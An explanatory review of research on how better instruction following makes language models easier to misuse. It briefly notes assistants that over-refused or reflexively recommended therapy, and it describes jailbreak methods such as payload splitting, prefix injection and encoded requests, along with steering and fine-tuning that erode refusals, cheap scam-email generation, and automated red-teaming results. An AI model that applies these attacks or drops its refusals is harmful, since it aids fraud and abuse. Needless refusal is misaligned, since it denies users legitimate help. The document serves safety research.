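# When better instruction following makes a model easier to misuse

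## What is instruction following, and why was misuse a concern from the start?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, within any limits the prompt sets. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, and a prompt is whatever a person types into it. If someone asks for a two-paragraph summary of a lease and gets two paragraphs about the lease, the model has followed the instruction. This ability is the main difference between a chatbot and the raw model underneath, and it is why people with no technical training can use these systems. The ability does not depend on the purpose of the request, so a model that has become better at writing a persuasive fundraising letter has probably also become better at writing a fraudulent one. Researchers have to measure whether such gains make misuse easier, and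 by how much. OpenAI raised this concern in 2022, when it published one of the first instruction-following models.

### From continuing text to carrying out requests

A raw language model only continues text. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned to predict the next word on pages from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. In an example from the paper's full version, both models received a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. That is a reasonable continuation, since writing assignments on the web often appear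 in lists. InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but they did not hand-pick the answers.

The training had three steps and relied on the judgment of about 40 contractors, called "labelers". In the first step, the labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next came comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked several answers from models, between four and nine at a time. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second, smaller model, the reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labelers' choices through this formula:

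$$P(\text{labeler prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are a coin flip. An answer that leads by 2 points should win about 88% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the model towards whatever scored well. Left to itself, this process overshoots, and the model ends up with answers that score highly and that people dislike. So OpenAI subtracted a penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model, and the quantity that training pushed up was

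$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how much straying costs. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because scores on standard language tests had slipped without it.

The effect was large for its time. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

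In the post announcing the models, OpenAI said that such a small amount of training can teach a model few new abilities, and that one can think of it as having "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to draw out. If that is right, GPT-3 could already write most of the harmful text that InstructGPT could, but people no longer needed any skill at prompting to get it.

Developers have added a great deal to the training process since InstructGPT, but its basic outline is the same. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, an assistant it released in September 2026, as a model pretrained on large datasets and then given substantial further training aimed at making its behaviour fit a written "constitution" of values.

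### What InstructGPT did when told to be offensive

InstructGPT was trained without a constitution, and Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They prioritized helpfulness in training because whether a text does harm depends on where it is used. A developer, for example, may want toxic sentences to train a filter that catches them. They had also tried having labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

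One of their tests measured the consequences fairly directly. They had each model complete 5,000 sentence openings of varying toxicity from a public dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and rated the completions with an automatic scorer, where higher means more toxic. They did this three times, once with an instruction to be polite and respectful, once with no instruction, and once with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible.

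| Model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| Imitation step only, 175 billion | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |
| GPT-3, 6 billion | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.261 |
| InstructGPT, 6 billion | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.512 |

With no instruction, the large GPT-3 and the large InstructGPT were about equally toxic. Asking for politeness didn't change GPT-3's toxicity score but lowered InstructGPT's by about a sixth. Asking for offensiveness raised GPT-3's score by about a quarter and InstructGPT's by 70%, and the score of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT more than doubled. The training had made the model respond more strongly to both instructions without making it more toxic by default.

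The model from the imitation step reacted to the offensive instruction no more than GPT-3 did, which suggests that most of the increase came with reinforcement learning. That result may also just reflect poor writing, since labelers rated the model's continuations as the least coherent, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or degenerate. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, hardly reacted either (0.228 with no instruction, 0.263 with the offensive one), so the effect seems to require a larger model. Because an offensive sentence is a mild harm, these scores are weak evidence about whether a model would help with a serious crime.

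Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that the models usually followed the user's instruction even if that could lead to real-world harm. They warned that making models better at following instructions "also makes them easier to misuse", for example to produce convincing misinformation or abusive content. OpenAI repeated the warning in its announcement. It said models would have to refuse certain instructions, and that getting them to do so reliably was an open research problem. Refusal means declining a request, and compliance means attempting it, even if the attempt is poor.

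According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had worked on malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had paid most attention to political influence operations. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not foreseen or had thought rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. An early defence, a cap on output length meant to stop long misleading articles, had little effect on rule-breaking. The same document reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, so customers had a strong reason to want the new models despite any risk.

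### Helpful, honest and harmless

To judge whether InstructGPT was better than GPT-3, OpenAI borrowed a standard from researchers at Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) proposes calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help.

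Suppose someone asks an AI for help building a bomb to use against other people. The AI can't help that person without harming the intended victims. Askell and colleagues define helpfulness as covering a task only "as long as this isn't harmful", which settles the conflict in the victims' favour but doesn't remove it. They contrast this case with milder ones, such as an honest answer that hurts the feelings of the person who wanted it. In that case, all the interests belong to one person, so it is possible, at least in principle, to weigh them and find what is best for that person. The bomb-maker and the victims, however, want incompatible things. Askell and colleagues conclude that a single AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with any two different people.

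Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what a given person or group wants. Misuse safety means that a system does not help people cause serious harm, even when they ask it to. Researchers disagree over whether "alignment" should cover both, but under these definitions a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. InstructGPT, for example, had a lot of intent alignment but little misuse safety.

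The two goals may be less opposed in practice than the bomb example suggests. Before any human-feedback training, Askell and colleagues got their model to act as an assistant by showing it 14 made-up conversations. None contained a refusal, but the model still often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because the conversations had given it the manner of a decent assistant. In the group's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate human judgments about helpfulness and harm. Models trained on helpfulness alone, however, were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both, which remained very helpful. Models trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones are now called helpful-only models, and developers still build them to find out what a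 system could do without its refusals.

### Scams at a cent apiece

OpenAI's 2022 warning was a prediction supported by one modest test. A year later, just after the release of ChatGPT, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined what a malicious user could get from the new models, and how much it would cost, in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*.

Kang and colleagues observed that a model which follows instructions well begins to resemble a computer. It can store text under a name, join pieces of text together, carry out steps in order, and choose what to do based on a condition. Security researchers have decades of experience with attacks on machines that can do this, and Kang and colleagues applied three of those attacks to language models. One disguises the words that would set off a filter, another breaks a request into harmless-looking fragments that the model puts back together,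 and the third places the request in a fictional scenario. All three are now called jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

The attack with fragments shows most clearly how instruction following itself makes misuse possible. A filter that checks the prompt has only the pieces to examine. The harmful request appears only when the model assembles them as instructed, so a model too weak to follow that instruction would be immune to the attack. Kang and colleagues take the analogy with computer programs further. In general, you can't tell what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it, so a filter that only inspects inputs is inherently limited. This argument is more suggestive than rigorous when applied to language models, and a provider can always inspect the output as well. OpenAI did so at the time, but the attacks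 got past that filter too.

The test used 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up private information), other scams and fake product endorsements. Plain requests for hate speech and conspiracy theories never got through, but plain requests for scams and fake endorsements always did, so those needed no attack. Disguised wording and fictional framing worked in every scenario, and splitting worked in 92% of those that OpenAI's defences had blocked at first. None of the prompts took more than ten tries to write.

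Kang and colleagues also had people rate how convincing the scam emails were, from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's first emails averaged 4.42, and those of the original GPT-3 averaged 1.66. OpenAI had changed more than instruction following between the two models, so the difference can't be attributed to that alone. A small instruction-trained model scored only 2.26 in the same test, which suggests that size and instruction training are both necessary. ChatGPT again led by a wide margin when the researchers asked for emails tailored to a particular victim, such as someone with sudden medical debt.

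They estimate that a generated email costs between 0.64 and 1.6 cents, against about 10 cents for a person's work. The human figure multiplies the lowest call-centre wage they could find, about 1.80 dollars an hour adjusted for inflation, by a typical call length of three minutes and twenty seconds. The person's work therefore costs roughly 6 to 16 times as much, and more where labour is better paid. The estimate covers only the writing, though a scammer also has to find victims, get past spam filters and move money.

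OpenAI patched many of the specific prompts after Kang and colleagues reported them in January 2023, but modified versions kept working. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that training models to resist attacks had improved over that year, but that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that jailbreaks persist because a model's training objectives conflict and its safety training does not cover all of its capabilities.

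### Two chances, multiplied

Kang and colleagues measured two separate things, how often the model produced the text and how good the text was. The distinction is worth making exact, because discussions of misuse often slide from one to the other. For a given harmful request,

$$P(\text{harmful assistance}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{good enough} \mid \text{complies})$$

The first factor is the chance that the model attempts the request. The second is the chance that an attempt is good enough to serve the person's purpose. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly sorts responses to harmless requests into four classes: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal.

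Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. Suppose a raw model attempts a certain harmful task half the time and otherwise produces something unrelated, and 4% of its attempts are good. The chance of harmful assistance is 0.50 × 0.04, or 2%. Instruction training raises compliance to 90% and the share of good attempts to 30%, so the chance rises to 27%. If the developer also trains the model to follow rules about what it must not help with, and compliance on this task falls to 5%, the chance drops to 1.5%, slightly lower than for the raw model. But 30% of the model's attempts would still be good, so the protection depends entirely on low compliance. A jailbreak that raised compliance to 60% without reducing the quality of the answers would raise the chance to 18%.

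Real cases roughly fit this pattern. Better instruction following raised the first factor when ChatGPT assembled a request from fragments that a filter had let through, and it very likely raised the second when scam emails went from clumsy to convincing. It can also lower the first factor, because a developer's safety rule is itself an instruction. InstructGPT became less toxic when told to be respectful, which GPT-3 did not, and training a model to follow its developer's rules relies on the same responsiveness. The factors can also change separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the generally available one, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so the two differ in compliance on those tasks despite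 having the same underlying ability.

The formula is true by definition, but it is easy to misuse. The second factor is conditional, and a jailbreak may change the quality of an answer as well as the chance of getting one, so it would be a mistake to multiply a compliance rate from a test with jailbreaks by a quality score from a test without them. "Good enough" also depends on who is asking, since an expert can repair a flawed answer that would leave a beginner stuck.

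A model may follow an instruction competently and still make no difference, if the person could have found the same material in a library or with a search engine. Uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with AI over what they achieve without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over openly available documents, search engines and ordinary software. Measuring it takes experiments that compare people with and without the model. The same paper reviewed the existing studies and judged that they suffered from samples that were too small, missing control groups and methods too inconsistent to compare.

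## Does making a model more helpful weaken its refusals?

Making a model more helpful can weaken its refusals. In several experiments, researchers made a model more helpful using only harmless material, and it then complied with harmful requests more often. Experiments that change a single model are the best evidence of cause and effect, because two different chatbots also differ in size, data and safety training. These experiments mostly concern the first of the two factors, the chance that a model complies at all. In some of them, though, refusals held up as helpfulness or skill rose. Whether refusals weaken seems to depend on what the extra training rewards.

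### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One attack in the paper tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model obeys it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model then answers the harmful request.

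Wei and colleagues checked that the instruction was causing the harmful answers. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving them. Another of their attacks forbade the wording that refusals normally use, and when they reversed its rules, the attack failed on every request in the test set.

The second reason is "mismatched generalization". A model learns general skills from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it has skills that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests written in a text encoding, and they answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and on over 96% of all the requests in the study. Wei and colleagues counted any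 on-topic answer as a success, regardless of its quality.

Those models are now more than three years old, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second idea by combining attacks that a model can resist individually. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because scale leaves the conflict between objectives in place and may widen the gap between skills and safety training unless developers extend the safety training too.

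None of this proves that a given model will refuse less if its developer makes it follow instructions better. Someone has to make the change and measure how often the model refuses to find out.

### Steering a model with harmless data

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, did this without any retraining. As a language model runs, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, a developer adds a fixed vector to those numbers to shift the model's behaviour:

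$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at some layer, $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Steering takes little compute, so developers can use it to adapt a model quickly. Earlier studies treated steering as something an attacker does. Xiong and colleagues instead considered a well-meaning developer who steers the model and attackers who can only prompt it.

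They built two vectors from harmless data. For the first, they paired each of 100 everyday instructions with the opening of a compliant answer and the opening of a refusal, then extracted the direction that separates the two in the model's activations. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model more likely to comply. For the second, they took 400 requests with and without an added demand for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and averaged the difference in activations. They then steered Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 whose parameters anyone can download and edit.

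Both vectors produced the gains a developer would want. The table shows those gains alongside the vectors' effect on refusals of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, when no jailbreak is used.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Same, compliance steering | Same, JSON steering |
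|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The main safety test used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that drew a response judged harmful. The first round put the requests to the models directly, with no added attack. Compliance steering raised the rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because an output format has no obvious connection to safety.

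Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until it works succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B. Its success rate rose to 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two other attacks, tried on only 50 requests, also did better against the steered model, but by two to seven requests. Chance could account for differences that small.

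The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. Both automatic judges recorded fewer refusals in every model under both kinds of steering. But the table uses only one judge's figures, and the other put the original Llama-3-8B's refusal rate at only 25%, falling to 11%. A more serious problem is that Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of the compliance push by looking for a setting that kept answers good and refusals of harmful questions low. A developer who only cared about usefulness would have no reason to want fewer of those refusals, and might have settled on a weaker push. Llama-3-8B also had little to gain from the push, since it refused only two of the 100 harmless requests without it.

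The researchers repeated the compliance test on 50 requests with GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI. The number of direct requests that succeeded rose from zero to three, and the rewriting attack's success rate rose from 62% to 84%.

They also built a compliance vector from half harmless and half harmful prompts, pairing the harmful ones with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3-8B refused only 1% of harmless requests. Its attack success rate was 5%, compared with 4% unsteered and 36% with the original vector in the same comparison. The model could therefore be made slightly more helpful without the large loss of safety. The original vector caused that loss because nothing in its data showed which requests the model should refuse.

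### A smaller margin, spent in the first few words

A small push can have a large effect because a steady change in a score can cause a rapid change in the probability calculated from it. Suppose the score $z$ is the log-odds that a model refuses a certain request, or the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of refusing to its chance of complying. The chance of refusal is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, as with the reward scores that predicted labelers' choices.

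If steering lowers $z$ from 2 to −1, the chance of refusal drops from 88% to 27%. The same shift lowers a score of 6 to 3, and the chance of refusal falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%. A short safety test might miss that second change, although the model now complies 19 times as often and an attacker needs only half as large a further shift to bring the chance of refusal down to 50%. GPT-OSS-20B fits this pattern, with a small rise under direct requests and a larger one under attack. The scores above are illustrative, but the size of the shift is realistic. If all 400 HarmBench requests had been equally hard, Llama-3-8B's rise from 2% to 38.5% would be a shift of about 3.4.

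Xiong and colleagues think steering uses up this margin at the very start of an answer. Their account builds on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one based on those before it. In the 2024 study, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The raw version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the raw model continue, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only how answers begin.

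Safety training appears to work mainly by changing how a model begins its answer. The raw and safety-trained models differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less after that. The safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers unaided, but they did so more than half the time when supplied with the beginning of one. The training process makes this likely because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful part, so it is almost never penalised for it.

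Xiong and colleagues found that steering also changed the first few tokens of the answer most, especially on harmful requests. This is close to guaranteed for the compliance vector, because they built it by contrasting openings. The JSON vector is better evidence. A JSON answer usually opens with a bracket where "I cannot" would have been.

They also proposed that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. But in the table above, compliance steering cut Llama-3-8B's refusals by 56 percentage points, compared with only three for JSON steering. So the map does not predict the loss of refusals very well, and the researchers treat it as a rough illustration.

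*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, though it relies on the 2024 work for this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, reports that models' activations continue to carry a clear signal of harmfulness deep into an answer, so the weakness may be less in recognising harm than in acting on it once the answer is under way. Separate research on the "refusal direction" covers how some of that signal can be edited directly.

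### Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions

Developers and their customers more often change a model by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share that scored 5.

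| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to get through than other harmful requests. Training with larger and noisier updates generally weakened refusals more.

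Another experiment comes closer to training a model for instruction following alone. The researchers wrote ten conversations in which the model presented itself as completely obedient and carried out harmless requests. The conversations contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged them. After fine-tuning on them, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7B. The test requests also addressed the model as an obedient agent, but that wording had produced no harmful answers from either model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples instead raised its share of harmful answers to 88.8%, about the same as the obedience examples did.

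Few developers would train a model to obey without limits, so the Alpaca and Dolly results are more relevant to normal practice. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models may forget their safety training as they learn other things, in which case any training could have the same effect. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, in which case learning to be helpful would itself weaken refusals.

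Newer work suggests that the type of harmless example matters a great deal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Llama-3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, but training the models to answer harmless prompts they had initially refused did much more. This taught them to answer where they would have refused, which could carry over to harmful requests not in the training data.

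Training a model to answer harmless prompts it had refused did not always make it answer harmful ones. In one comparison, the original model refused two sets of harmless prompts about equally often, 91% and 94% of the time. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 69% with the first set and 5% with the second. The difference was that the second set had a superficial feature that the model could learn to ignore without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the gap is more informative than the exact figures.

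This result is awkward for developers who want to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, because the obvious fix is to train on the requests it wrongly declines. It is also evidence against forgetting as the sole explanation, since forgetting would not depend so heavily on whether the model used to refuse the requests in the training data. Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary data weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), citing earlier studies, still treats severe weakening from as few as 100 harmless examples as a current problem.

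### Losing refusals while training to refuse

A model can even lose refusals when helpfulness plays no part in the training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied direct preference optimization, a common alternative to the reward-model method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred ($y^+$) and one not ($y^-$), and adjusts the model directly to widen the gap

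$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

The gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer 50% of the time, the other answer 40% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. Training could cut the first to 20% and the second to 2%. The preferred answer would go from 1.25 times as likely as the other to ten times as likely, so the training would have worked by this measure, even though 78% of the model's answers would now be something else.

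Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The responses that become more likely can be the opposite of what the trainer wanted. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

They then trained two models only to refuse unsafe requests. The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the training pairs, and the training made one refusal less likely in favour of another very similar one. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most clearly, by a measure based on the model's activations, prevented the fall.

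Razin and colleagues do not claim that this always happens, and developers have used the method successfully on many models. But if refusals can collapse in a model that nobody was trying to make more helpful, a drop in refusals after helpfulness training in the other experiments may come partly from the mechanics of the training.

### Gaining skill without losing refusals

Some training raises ability and leaves refusals roughly unchanged. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some had gone through reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and only correct answers earn a reward. Others had learned by imitating worked solutions. On average across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points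 after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after imitation.

Much of the average decline came from a specialist maths model that had few refusals to lose, since it gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest test set before the training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which already refused most harmful requests, the share of harmful answers on that test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, although it hardly changed on the other four. The imitation-trained models had also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

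Cho and colleagues have a mathematical argument for why refusals should survive. Call each broad way of answering a prompt $r$, and let $g(r)$ be how often it earns the reward and $s(r)$ how often it is safe. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each $r$ by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $\beta$ is the penalty for straying from the original model. The average safety of the answers therefore changes by

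$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The top line of the formula is the covariance, which is negative when safer answers tend to get lower rewards. In a maths problem, being right has almost nothing to do with being safe, so the change in safety should be close to zero. The formula also suggests that safety falls if raters reward any answer that carries out the request, because refusing a harmful request then gets a lower reward than complying. The argument treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, so it can't exclude spillover from one kind of prompt to another, which happened with Alpaca and Dolly.

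Solving equations is also a narrower skill than following instructions. These results are evidence that a model can become more capable and keep most of its refusals, but they don't show what happens when it becomes more willing to do what users ask.

### When raters reward helpfulness

In early work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues also tested the reward models behind their easily provoked helpfulness-only models. They trained these reward models on 42,000 human comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison picked the wrong answer far more often than chance when tested on the other. That makes sense for a request such as help planning a bank robbery, where a more detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful.

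Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data removed most of the conflict between them, and larger reward models lost less accuracy to what remained. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones. A model that can tell them apart can refuse the harmful requests and help with the reasonable ones, but that doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous requests.

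Training too hard for harmlessness also caused problems. Some of their earlier assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, apparently because a stock response to sensitive topics is much easier to learn than a useful one.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request is harmful, but training a reward model on harmlessness can also make it better at judging whether an answer followed the user's instructions. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained on harmlessness did better on harder tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful, including a test of precise instruction following.

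### What small models can and cannot show

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 and 2024. The newer tests on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B found an effect in the same direction, but none of the experiments altered a leading commercial model of 2026. Small models are enough to show that harmless data can weaken refusals, and they let researchers inspect activations and repeat a test under many conditions. But they are a poor guide to how much refusals would weaken in a system with far more safety training.

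Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tests but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better, at least when the prompt contained no worked examples. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. It isn't clear whether small models would overstate or understate the risk to refusals in large ones, because Bai and colleagues' larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better, while Wei and colleagues expected models' skills to grow faster than safety training could keep up.

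A developer can retest a model's refusals after each change and fix any weakening before release. Customers who fine-tune or steer the finished model may not think to retest them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues give the example of someone who adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never finds out that the new training has weakened it.

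## Are more capable models easier to jailbreak?

It depends on the attack. More capable models are usually better at refusing plain harmful requests and at resisting attackers weaker than themselves, but they are often worse at resisting harmful requests disguised in ways that take some skill to understand. This evidence comes from comparing different models, so it covers a much wider range of systems than the steering and fine-tuning experiments but is weaker for establishing causes.

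### Attackers and targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers tested 22 open-weight attackers against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairs. They had removed the attackers' refusals, since a model with its refusals intact usually declines to attack another. They used four automated attacks that imitate human testers, in which the attacker tries tactics such as role play, persuasion or gradual escalation. In most of these attacks, the attacker reads the target's reply before trying again. Each target faced 50 requests from HarmBench, and an attack succeeded if any of about 25 attempts produced a harmful answer.

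The models' average success as attackers rose almost in a straight line with their score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. Scores on the social science parts predicted success better than scores on the science and maths parts, which may mean persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

Stronger models were also harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's exam score rose toward 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly once the target scored higher.

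Panfilov and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. They convert the exam scores of the attacker, $a$, and the target, $t$, to log-odds and take the difference as the capability gap:

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta + b)}}$$

The number $k$ sets how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. When the target is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 41% on the exam, the fitted values are $k = 1.45$ and $b = -0.43$. With these values, an equally capable attacker should succeed on about 39% of requests. An attack by Vicuna-7B, an older model that scored 21%, should succeed on 14% of requests, and one by Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 62%, should succeed on 69%.

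The fitted values of $b$ vary widely between targets. An attacker as capable as its target should succeed about 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B but only about 2% of the time against Llama-2-13B. The second figure is rough because the curve fits the Llama-2 models badly. The three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B were far more robust than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and note that later Llama models were no longer unusually robust.

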